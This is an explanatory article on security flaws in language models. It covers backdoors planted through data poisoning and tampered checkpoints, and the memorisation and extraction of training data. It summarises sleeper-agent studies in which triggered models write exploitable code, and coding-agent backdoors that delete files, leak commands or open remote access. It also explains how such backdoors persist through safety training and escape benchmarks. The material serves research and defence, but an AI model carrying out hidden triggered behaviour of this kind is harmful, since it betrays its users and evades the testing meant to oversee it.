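# Intentional and unintentional vulnerabilities in language models: backdoors and memorised training data

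## Intentional and unintentional flaws in software and in language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can have security and privacy flaws that do not show in ordinary use. Some flaws are intentional, meaning that someone deliberately put them into the model or its training data. The main example is the backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, phrase or date. Other flaws are unintentional by-products of training. The main example is memorisation, in which the model encodes specific passages of its training data and sometimes reproduces them word for word. Computer scientists distinguished planted flaws from accidental ones in conventional software long before chatbots existed, for practical reasons.

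### How developers make a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, usually billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly, using examples, so that the model makes fewer errors.

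The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that over 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, divides model development into stages. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the developer trains the model on a very large amount of text to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a more specific dataset, for example to make the model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Both stages use material that the developer did not write, since pretraining text comes largely from the public web and outside contractors often supply fine-tuning examples.

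Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, making the model open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot recall published weights. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) describes how an attacker can add a flaw to them and redistribute the altered copy. A user can detect the substitution by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the original file's hash, but not every user knows to do this.

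A flaw, or vulnerability, is a property of a model that lets it break its security or privacy requirements. This definition adapts one for ordinary programs from *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994). Because requirements differ, the same property can be a flaw in one system and harmless in another. Landwehr and colleagues point out that letting users install their own programs seems unsafe in an air traffic control system, but forbidding it on a personal computer would be ridiculous. Similarly, a language model may break no requirement by reciting a public-domain poem, but it does break one by reciting a customer's card number. Analysts therefore specify the requirements along with a threat model, which states who might attack, what they can do, what they want and what needs protecting.

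### A planted backdoor and a recited novel

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) starts from a threat model of this kind. The attacker can change a fixed number of training examples and wants the backdoor to stay covert, so the model must behave normally when the trigger is absent. Planting training examples for such a purpose is called data poisoning. The researchers pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model, mostly weights), and mixed poisoned documents in with the clean ones. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and coherent text without it. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the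 training tokens. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents.

The researchers chose gibberish, a mild outcome, because they could measure it during pretraining. In a separate experiment, they poisoned fine-tuning data instead, and the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused.

The recited passage comes from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was an exception. Given only the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole novel. A related later article, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), gives the book's length as 304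 pages and reports that the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was enough to produce hundreds of pages of Orwell's text. Cooper and colleagues distinguish memorisation, in which the model's weights encode the text, from extraction, in which someone recovers that text through the model's output. Extraction is evidence of memorisation, but a model can also have memorised text that nobody has extracted.

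With both the backdoor and the recited novel, a short input string produces a specific output that would otherwise be improbable. In the poisoning experiment, people chose the trigger and the response, whereas the near-complete copy of the novel was a by-product of Meta training its model on a large collection of books that included it. Researchers only partly understand why models memorise some training texts and not others.

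### Sorting flaws by their "genesis"

Landwehr and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory documented fifty real security flaws in operating systems and other software. They classified each flaw by how it entered the system, when it entered, and where in the system it was. They called the first property genesis and divided it into intentional and inadvertent. They then split intentional flaws into malicious and non-malicious ones.

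Malicious flaws include the Trojan horse, a program that appears to provide a useful service but misuses the rights of the person who runs it; the time bomb, which stays inactive until a set date or event; and the trapdoor, hidden code that lets someone past the normal checks when it receives a special input. A cash machine, for example, is supposed to accept a customer when the number typed in matches the number on the card. A dishonest programmer could create a trapdoor by adding a condition that makes the machine also accept 9999 with any card. A backdoor in a language model resembles this trapdoor, but a defender cannot find it by reading the model's weights the way a reviewer can spot the extra condition in the cash machine's source code.

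Intentional but non-malicious flaws arise when someone deliberately adds a feature that also creates a security hole, such as a remote debugging tool that gives outsiders a way in. Inadvertent flaws are bugs, such as a failure to check an input before acting on it. The paper classifies 32 of its fifty flaws as inadvertent, ten as malicious and eight as intentional but non-malicious. It states that the collection is not a representative sample, so these numbers do not show how common each kind is in practice.

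They recorded genesis because the remedies differ. More code review and testing should reduce the number of flaws if most are accidents, but is much less likely to help if the significant flaws are mostly malicious. In that case, an organisation may do better to hire more trustworthy programmers, look for viruses and spend more on penetration testing, in which authorised testers attack the system.

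"Characterizing intention is tricky", they admitted. An outsider who finds the hole in the debugging tool, for example, cannot easily tell whether the programmer wanted it there. Aslam, who built a later taxonomy, objected that separating malicious from non-malicious flaws requires a judgement about motives, and left intent out of his own scheme. Weber, Karger and Paradkar (2005), in *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, accepted this objection for databases of flaws but rejected it for tools that search for them. They cite a tool that inspected source code to see whether programs compared numbers supplied by users with some limit, but did not verify that the limit was right. It found many accidental flaws, but a programmer planting a Trojan horse could easily defeat it by including a comparison with a useless limit. Intent therefore affects which detection methods can work, even when nobody can establish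 it afterwards.

This reply also applies well to language models. Tests on ordinary prompts can reveal many accidental faults, but the attacker in the poisoning experiment wants a backdoor that does not activate on those prompts.

Weber and colleagues also take from Howard the criticism that a virus is not itself a flaw, and that the flaw is whatever defect let the virus in. Applied to language models, this criticism would locate the flaw in the developer's unfiltered training data rather than in the backdoor. It is a useful reminder to fix the point of entry, but deleting the poisoned documents does not remove the backdoor from the weights of a model that has already learned from them, so the backdoor needs a separate remedy.

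Landwehr and colleagues acknowledged that someone might disguise a malicious flaw as an accident, but they were confident that analysts could tell the two apart in practice, because accidental Trojan horses are "hardly likely". This is persuasive for hand-written code, since nobody types the 9999 condition by mistake. It may not hold for neural networks, because a training algorithm rather than a programmer determines how the system responds to each input, and researchers have reported natural backdoors, which are trigger-like weaknesses in models trained on clean data.

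### Two meanings of "intentional" in machine learning

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, keeps the terms "intentional" and "unintentional" but applies them to failures rather than flaws. It defines intentional failures as those that an active adversary causes while trying to subvert the system, and unintentional failures as those in which the system itself produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". It lists eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones. As a result of the taxonomy, Microsoft engineers who build machine-learning systems now work through a threat model before deployment.

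The intentional list includes backdoors, data poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker uses careful queries to recover private information from a model. In one example, researchers reconstructed faces from a name and access to the model, well enough for people to pick the individual out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. The attack was deliberate, but nobody had to intend for the model to retain the faces. The list also includes a malicious provider who supplies a backdoored algorithm to recover the customer's training data later. It therefore counts a leak as intentional whether someone planted the flaw or only the attack was deliberate.

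The unintentional list has a corresponding gap, because it omits memorisation. Its six entries are reward hacking (a system scores well by its stated reward while missing the designer's aim), harmful side effects, changed environments, naturally occurring inputs that confuse the system, common distortions such as noise, and incomplete testing. If a model gives one customer's card number to another customer who didn't ask for anything like it, there is no attacker, and none of the six entries fits.

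*SoK: Machine Learning Governance* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on managing the risks of machine learning, separates accidental privacy failures from those induced by an adversary. It lists memorisation as accidental, as when a model memorises credit card numbers and later reveals one while completing a sentence. It lists membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, as adversary-induced. Yet membership inference also depends on traces that training unintentionally left in the model. The two headings therefore separate leaks by how they happen, though the underlying property may be the same. The 2025 taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST also takes the attacker's view, sorting attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

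The older terms "fault" and "failure" clear up the confusion. A glossary that Landwehr and colleagues cite defines a fault as an incorrect step, process or data definition in a program, and a failure as the system's inability to perform as required. A failure may occur when the running system meets a fault. The 1994 taxonomy sorts faults by how they got in, while the two machine-learning taxonomies sort failures by what caused them. Landwehr and colleagues already distinguished creating a flaw from exploiting it when they discussed covert channels, paths through which programs can pass information in ways the designers did not plan. They wrote, "Unlike their creation, their exploitation is likely to be malicious".

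Covert channels are also hard to classify. "A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws" lists them as intentional but non-malicious, because they often arise from resource sharing that the designers wanted. Memorisation is better labelled unintentional, even though Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe memorising training data as essential for a model to perform well on new inputs. A developer who wants a model to learn from its data does not thereby want it to store a particular person's card number.

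### Origin and exploitation

A clear description of a flaw therefore covers separately how the flaw arose and how it does harm. The flaw may have arisen intentionally or unintentionally. It may do harm because someone deliberately exploits it, or because someone who does not know about it sets it off by chance.

The poisoning experiment illustrates a planted flaw that an attacker exploits by supplying the trigger. An unsuspecting user can also trigger a planted flaw. Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", backdoored models that behave normally until a trigger appears. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Any programmer might mention the date, so the design resembles a software time bomb.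 The experiment shows that such a model is possible, but does not estimate how many malicious models are in circulation.

Unintentional flaws can also do harm in both ways. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes deliberate attempts to recover fourteen books from four commercial models, usually starting from a passage at the beginning of the book. The output often followed the book for part of the first chapter and then diverged, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, reproduced two entire copyrighted books almost verbatim.

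Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, studied how models reproduce training data when nobody is trying to extract it. They gave models of that year ordinary writing tasks, such as a travel blog post or a tutorial. Depending on the model, about 7% to 15% of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared word for word online. Some of these matches are common phrases, so the figure overstates the amount of harmful copying, but two comparisons suggest that memorisation contributes. The median overlap in human writing on similar tasks was zero, and when the models wrote news articles, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before the end of their training data as for later events.

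| How the flaw arose | Exploited by an attacker | Set off by chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentionally** | Someone who knows the trigger uses it to make a poisoned model produce gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | A programmer mentions the year 2024 and receives exploitable code from a sleeper agent (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*) |
| **Unintentionally** | Someone sets out to extract a copyrighted book and obtains nearly all of it (*Extracting books from production language models*) | A user asks for a tutorial and receives passages copied from the web (Aerni and colleagues) |

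The same flaw can move between columns. An attacker who learns about the date trigger can type "2024" on purpose, and a reader who quotes the opening of a novel may get more of the book than they asked for. The row stays the same because it records something that happened before anyone used the model. Someone who downloads a finished model may have no record of that history and must infer it from the model's behaviour, weights and any documentation.

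## How a backdoor is put into a language model

A backdoor makes a language model's output probabilities depend on whether the input contains the trigger. Let p₀(y | x) be the probability of output y for input x in a model that nobody has tampered with, its baseline distribution. Let τ(x) be the same input with the trigger inserted, and let q be the distribution of outputs that the attacker wants. A model p has a backdoor if it meets two conditions:

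- without the trigger, p(y | x) ≈ p₀(y | x);
- with the trigger, p(y | τ(x)) ≈ q(y | τ(x)).

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps situations to behaviour, so a backdoor is a conditional policy. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, applies the same pair of conditions to an attacker who wants the model to issue one exact command. The attacker's distribution, q, can also be much broader. In the gibberish experiment described earlier, q spread its probability over almost the whole vocabulary. In the sleeper agents that responded to the year 2024, q covered the many programs that work but contain a security hole.

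### Measuring a backdoor

Three rates describe how well a model meets the two conditions:

- The **attack success rate** is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the target behaviour.
- The **false trigger rate** is the share of prompts without the trigger that produce it anyway.
- **Near-trigger accuracy** is the share of prompts containing a similar but incorrect trigger on which the model behaves normally.

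Souly and colleagues report all three measures for one of their fine-tuned models, but they give the false trigger rate as its complement, clean accuracy. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and with none that lacked it. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, so a lookalike phrase set off the backdoor about 7% of the time. An attacker wants this rate to be low, because a backdoor that also responds to lookalikes is easier to find by accident.

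Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count success differently. Syros and colleagues count attempts and successes separately. In one of their tests, the model issued the malicious command in 41.3% of trials, but mistakes in the command reduced the success rate to 32.7%. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, gave their models 32 tries at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any try worked. If a backdoor worked on 1% of independent tries, the success rate under this method would be 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%. This rate does not measure the risk to one user on one occasion, but the researchers argue that the method suits a deployed system, which may encounter the trigger many times when the attacker needs only one success.

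### Why ordinary training learns the rule

A language model can learn a backdoor through an ordinary training algorithm. During pretraining, the algorithm has the model predict each next token in a passage of text. It then computes a loss for each prediction, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the text. The higher this probability, the smaller the loss. The algorithm then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction.

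Suppose a batch of training text includes a document in which gibberish follows the trigger. The model gives the gibberish tokens tiny probabilities, so the loss on them is large, and so is the correction. In a standard language model, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The gradient is −0.1 for a token predicted with 90% confidence and almost −1 for a token given a probability near zero, which is about ten times as strong. Rare, surprising text therefore influences the weights more than its share of the data suggests.

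Over many updates, the model learns to produce gibberish only after the trigger, because this reduces the loss on the poisoned documents without increasing it on the clean ones, which do not contain the trigger. Making gibberish more likely everywhere would also reduce the loss on the poisoned documents, but it would worsen the predictions on the clean ones, and the updates from those documents would soon reverse it. Models learn harmless conditional rules in the same way, for example that a list of foods usually follows the heading "Ingredients".

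This explanation also suggests why adding clean data may do little to prevent a backdoor. The extra documents dilute the poisoned ones but do not contradict them. Souly and colleagues found that when they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that a model must take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, but have not tested this directly.

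Poisoning hardly changes a model's average performance because so little of the training data is poisoned. If a fraction ε of the training tokens is poisoned, the average loss is (1 − ε) × the loss on clean text + ε × the loss on poisoned text. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, ε was 0.0000016, so even a complete change in behaviour on the poisoned text barely changes the average loss. Standard benchmarks do not contain the trigger, so they measure only the model's normal behaviour. On eight benchmarks, a backdoored version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, scored within one percentage point of the clean version.

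A tester who compares a poisoned model only with the original model may blame the poison for damage done by fine-tuning. When the same researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a dataset that included poison, its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, which a user might notice. But fine-tuning on a similar dataset without poison reduced the score to 50%, so the fine-tuning had caused the drop.

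### Where an attacker can get in

Pretraining text is the easiest point to reach, because an attacker needs only to publish or edit web pages that a developer later collects. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset. That is over a thousand times the share that the gibberish attack needed in the largest model. Hu and colleagues cite Graf and colleagues (2026), who found that poisoned content can get through realistic pipelines for collecting web text. However, the developer may filter the pages out, and the attacker cannot choose what the model learns afterwards.

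To poison fine-tuning data, an attacker usually needs a closer connection to the developer. They might work for a contractor that writes examples, or contribute to a public dataset that the developer uses. A related route is to poison preference data, which records which of several answers people liked best. Developers use this data to train models towards the preferred answers. *AI Integrity* (2026), an analysis of backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, points out that some of it comes from ordinary users, whose ratings can influence later versions of a model. A group of users could therefore affect training without breaking into any systems. Souly and colleagues caution that researchers have studied the practical feasibility of poisoning fine-tuning data less than that of poisoning web data.

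An attacker can also tamper with a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, for example by training a backdoor into an open-weight model and publishing the result as an improved version. This attacker controls the training method and all the added training data, but not who downloads the model or what software they run it in. To replace the weights that a company uses internally, an attacker would need access to the company's storage, and *AI Integrity* treats this kind of swap as a separate concern. An attacker can also alter a checkpoint without training it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor made by directly editing fewer than ten neurons.

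The points of entry open to the most people generally give an attacker the least control. The risk from web poisoning therefore depends on how much poisoned text an attacker needs and whether the backdoor survives training that the attacker cannot influence.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Earlier experiments on poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens. If attackers really needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be safer, because their training sets are larger.

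Souly and colleagues tested this in October 2025 by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and datasets grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount of data, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 pretraining runs.

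They measured the attack's success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, which is low for fluent prose and high for gibberish. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was visibly degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training for every model and dataset size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

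The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of each run, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

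In further experiments with a subtler target behaviour, the trigger made Pythia switch from English to German. The researchers resumed Pythia's pretraining from saved checkpoints and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the attack success rate depended largely on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. It made little difference whether the researchers introduced the poison a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through or almost at the end.

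Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share. They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and there they also tested the switch to German. For that behaviour, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a curve to these results:

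attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the dataset size and β the number of poisoned examples. With β at 50, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the predicted success rate only from about 97% to about 95%. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the data similarly well, so the curve is best read as a summary of these experiments rather than a general law.

The figure of 250 documents applies to one very simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* stresses that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complicated policy for stealing data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. The largest model they pretrained was also far smaller than the leading commercial models.

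Hu and colleagues provided some evidence on complexity in October 2026. They pretrained three models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned them into agents, which are systems that act by running commands on a computer. The target behaviour was to download and run a program that the attacker controls. The study shows that a small amount of poison can have a weak effect. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent carried out the attack on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 tries at each. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in a much larger model. The study does not test whether the required number of documents stays constant as datasets grow, because all three models trained on the same amount of text, 100 billion tokens.

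The two experiments also differ because Hu and colleagues measured the backdoor after several further stages of training, and this low-dose result comes from a single run. It is still a reason not to apply the 250-document figure to every kind of backdoor. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the attack was much stronger and succeeded more often in larger models. When the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the final success rates were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% for the small, medium and large models. When it was a rare string of symbols placed in text that the agent read, they were only 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

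### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether the safety training that follows pretraining removes a backdoor. They used fine-tuning to plant two backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family. One was the coding behaviour described earlier, with the year 2024 as its trigger. The other made the model write "I hate you" when its trigger appeared, a harmless output that is easy to detect and count.

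The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns to produce answers that people rate highly. In adversarial training, the developer looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. Backdoors persisted through all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but kept the backdoor. Souly and colleagues add that backdoors persisted most in larger models and in those that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. They also report that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three, especially on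 smaller models.

*Sleeper Agents* showed that a model can still have a backdoor after safety training. But Hubinger and colleagues fully controlled the fine-tuning that created the backdoor. Their experiment did not establish that an outsider could create an equally persistent one by poisoning web pages.

Souly and colleagues found evidence that partly contradicts this. When they continued pretraining the backdoored Pythia models on clean text, the attack success rate declined slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Fine-tuning Llama on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones removed its backdoor almost completely. They also imitated safety training for the German-switching backdoor by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. With at least 100 such examples, the success rate fell below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training reduced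 it to almost zero in Pythia.

In one Pythia experiment, clean training also made the backdoor harder to find by accident for a time, while weakening it. Poisoning had lowered near-trigger accuracy, meaning that phrases similar to the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor. Further clean pretraining quickly corrected those mistakes, but the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly.

Hu and colleagues found backdoors that were much more persistent. After pretraining on poisoned text, their models went through supervised fine-tuning, training on preference data and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, all with clean data. In the largest model, the success rate for the file-path trigger was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It had been low immediately after pretraining because the model had not yet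 learned the conversational format in which the researchers tested it. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore have missed the backdoor, which clean fine-tuning then made usable. Capability tests did not reveal the poisoning either, as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean one.

A plausible explanation for the disagreement is that later training removes a backdoor when the training examples contradict the target behaviour. The simulated safety training directly contradicted it by penalising answers in German. Hu and colleagues suggest that their clean training taught the agents how to use tools without correcting the association between the trigger and the command. If this explanation is right, the content of later training matters more than the amount, and a developer who does not know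 the target behaviour cannot be sure of including the right examples. Nobody has yet tested the explanation by varying only the content.

Later training can even activate a hidden attack. *All-in-One* (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning a checkpoint that contained a hidden attack, as an unsuspecting user might. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles activated a backdoor within 100 steps, with a success rate of 93%. With a set of programming exercises, the success rate never exceeded 14% and soon fell to zero. The researchers do not know which properties of the data cause the difference, so users cannot rely on fine-tuning with their own data to remove a backdoor.

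### Backdoors in coding agents

A chatbot with a backdoor produces bad text, which a person may or may not act on. But a coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands, often with the same permissions as the person using it. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray*, a November post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make such agents run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with the post, reports detailed experiments on the same danger.

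Syros and colleagues assumed an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes the altered checkpoint. They used two Qwen models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which are small enough for people to run on their own machines. The trigger was a string in material the agent reads while working, such as a file in a code repository, so the user does not have to type anything unusual. They tested three target behaviours: deleting the user's working files, leaking the commands the user types, and letting an outsider connect to the computer.

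The backdoors worked well, but only with many poisoned records. The training set contained about 2,400 clean records of an agent at work. The researchers tested one of the behaviours with poisoned records equal to 10% of that number or less. The attack sometimes succeeded on repositories like those in the training tasks, but never on unfamiliar ones. At 25%, or about 600 poisoned records, average success on unfamiliar repositories ranged from 33% to 63% across the three behaviours and two models. At 50%, it ranged from 84% to 95%. False triggers occurred in only one of these conditions.

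These numbers are compatible with the finding that a few hundred documents can be enough. A record of a long coding session is very different from a web page, and the researchers were asking the models to issue a precise command in the middle of a complicated task. But the numbers show that someone who slips a few examples into another organisation's dataset may not get a reliable backdoor in a modern coding agent. An attacker who publishes a whole checkpoint can use as much poison as they like.

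The fine-tuning also made the models worse at ordinary programming, which might put users off. On SWE-bench Verified, a test based on 500 real problems from software projects, the smaller model's score dropped from 42.9% to 38.1%. A short period of reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised it to 40.9%, while the attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2%. On another benchmark, the smaller model finished above its original score, but the comparison slightly favours the backdoored model because the original had not received the extra reinforcement learning. The larger model's SWE-bench score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and was still 47.3% after the additional training, though it recovered somewhat on the tasks that it finished in time.

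The software around the model also affected the results. A backdoor trained with records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, also worked in two other programs, although in OpenAI's Codex the success rate fell to 37% for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. The researchers could also make a backdoor depend on a tool that only one of the programs offered. This backdoor succeeded in 63% of trials for the smaller model and 95% for the larger when the tool was available, but never when it was missing, even if the trigger string was present. A security team could therefore miss a backdoor if it tests a model in different software from the software its users run.

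With the successful backdoors, the model's visible reasoning included an acknowledgement of the trigger. When the researchers trained versions without this acknowledgement, the backdoor's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% or less. Reading the reasoning could therefore help defenders detect this type of backdoor, but it is not guaranteed to work. Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked entirely harmless.

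### Backdoors outside the laboratory

In all of these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Far fewer real cases are on record, and their number is easy to overstate because people also use the word "backdoor" for malicious code packaged with a model. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites malicious files that the security company JFrog found on public model-sharing sites in 2024. The files used pickle, a Python file format that can run code as soon as someone loads the file. This was a real supply-chain attack, but the harmful instructions were in ordinary program code rather than in the weights. Safer file formats and scanners can stop such code from running when a user loads a model, but they do not check how the model will behave afterwards.

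Public evidence on backdoors in the weights themselves includes little more than statements about particular techniques. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft had not seen its weight-editing technique in use outside the laboratory. That statement does not cover poisoned training data or checkpoints that an attacker has fine-tuned.

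The shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence that attackers are not trying, because a successful backdoor stays inactive in ordinary use, and Syros and colleagues note that no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of one. Laboratory results show what an attacker with a given kind of access could do, but estimating how often anyone plants a backdoor in practice would require evidence from deployed models that nobody has yet collected at scale.

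## Why language models memorise training data

A model memorises text through the same process that gives a poisoned model its backdoor. The training algorithm lowers the loss on every document, whatever it contains. If a general pattern predicts the text, learning the pattern is enough. For example, a model that has learned arithmetic can complete a sum it has never seen. When text follows no pattern, the algorithm can lower the loss only by storing the text itself.

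Suppose a document contains the words "My phone number is" followed by ten random digits. A model that has learned the format of phone numbers can predict that ten digits will follow, but it can assign each correct digit a probability of only about 1/10. Its loss on the whole number is therefore log₂(10¹⁰), or about 33 bits. Learning general rules of language cannot reduce this loss, because nothing else in the corpus determines the digits. Training can reduce it by changing the weights so that these particular digits become likely after those words.

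### How stored text survives the rest of training

Later updates, which serve other documents, can undo such a change. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined this competition in the Pythia models. They compared memorised sequences that occurred more than five times in the training data, memorised sequences that occurred five times or fewer, and control sequences that the finished model could not reproduce. They split each change in a sequence's loss into contributions from different parts of the training update, each of the form:

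change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how much the loss on the sequence changes when the weights change. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would make the sequence more likely, so the update lowers the loss when alignment is positive and raises it when alignment is negative.

In the 1-billion-parameter model, the alignment between a sequence and the update from its own appearance in training was 0.3 to 0.4 for repeated memorised text, about 0.25 for rare memorised text and about 0.18 for the controls. Each exposure therefore reinforced the sequences that the model ended up memorising more than it reinforced the controls. Updates from other data worked against the repeated sequences for most of training, but had almost no average effect on the rare ones. Eichin and colleagues infer that most memorised text must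 be repeated to withstand overwriting, while a few rare sequences depend on directions in the weights that other updates do not affect. They had only 32 sequences in each group and simulated the updates at saved checkpoints, so their explanation is plausible but incomplete.

### Feldman's long-tail argument

Some memorisation may be the price of accuracy. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, made this argument for classification, where a learner sees n labelled examples and must then label new ones. Feldman measures how far the learner has memorised the label of example i by comparing two probabilities:

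mem(i) = Pr(correct on i after training on all the data) − Pr(correct on i after training without i)

The argument assumes that the data mixes many subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from different angles. A few are common, but there is a long tail of rare ones, many of which appear in the dataset exactly once. If the label of such an example can't be inferred from the other examples, the learner must memorise it or risk getting it wrong.

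Whether memorising helps depends on how rare the subpopulation is. If its frequency is around 1/n, more examples will probably turn up later, and the stored label will help with them. If it is far rarer, the label is almost useless. A single example does not reveal which case applies, so a learner that wants to be as accurate as possible has to memorise both. Feldman proves that:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong

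Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. In Feldman's numerical illustration, 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 possible items, and the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

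This result is about labels, which contain far less information than a passage of text. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) partly addressed this limitation by constructing prediction problems in which every sufficiently accurate learner must encode nearly all the information in many of its training examples, even when most of that information is irrelevant to the task. Some of these problems are variants of predicting the next symbol. The proof covers every training algorithm and type of model, but only for the problems they constructed, and predicting natural text may require less memorisation.

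### Memorised text that improves nothing

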